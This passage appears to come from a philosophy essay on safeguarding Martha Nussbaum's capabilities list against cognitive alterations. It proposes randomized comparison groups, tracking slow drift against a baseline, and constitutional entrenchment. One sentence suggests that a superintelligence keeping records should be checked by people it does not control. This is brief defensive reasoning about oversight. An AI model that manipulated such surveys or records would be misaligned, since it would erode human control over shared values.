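The revisions of the 1990s suggest a better test. Nussbaum could explain them to people who accepted the earlier list and persuade them without any change to their brains. A society could compare people who have had an alteration with similar people who have not. If both groups come to think that grief is unimportant after hearing the same arguments, the arguments are probably responsible, but if only the altered group does, the alteration probably is.

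People who refuse treatment may differ from those who accept it, so the comparison would work best if volunteers received the treatment in random order. Those still waiting would form the comparison group, so researchers would have to collect the answers before treating the last volunteers.

A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the treated people were wrong. A deaf woman who gains hearing may start to value music because she now knows what it is. But keeping an item that treated people no longer care about does them little harm, since nobody has to use a capability, while removing it could harm untreated people a great deal. So it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for removing an item than for keeping it, and to use the list in force before an alteration to decide whether to permit it.

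Goldin's small steps call for a further precaution. Suppose that 98 percent of people regard autonomous choice as essential, and the figure falls by one point a year. No single year's drop would cause alarm, but after 49 years only a minority would hold that view. The society would need to compare each result with the first one and record the arguments that persuaded people along the way. Clark complains that Nussbaum refers only vaguely to the discussions in India that led her to revise the list. A superintelligence could easily keep a full record, but someone else should hold a copy, and people the system doesn't control should write the survey questions and count the answers.

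People could use even a fair procedure for revising the list to abolish the procedure itself. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy. The same protection could cover the capabilities people need to revise the list, including practical reason, free expression and political participation. Because the meanings of words can drift, the protection should include practical tests. For a brain implant that helps its user make decisions, the tests could be whether she ever rejects its suggestions and whether she can still plan her week with it switched off.
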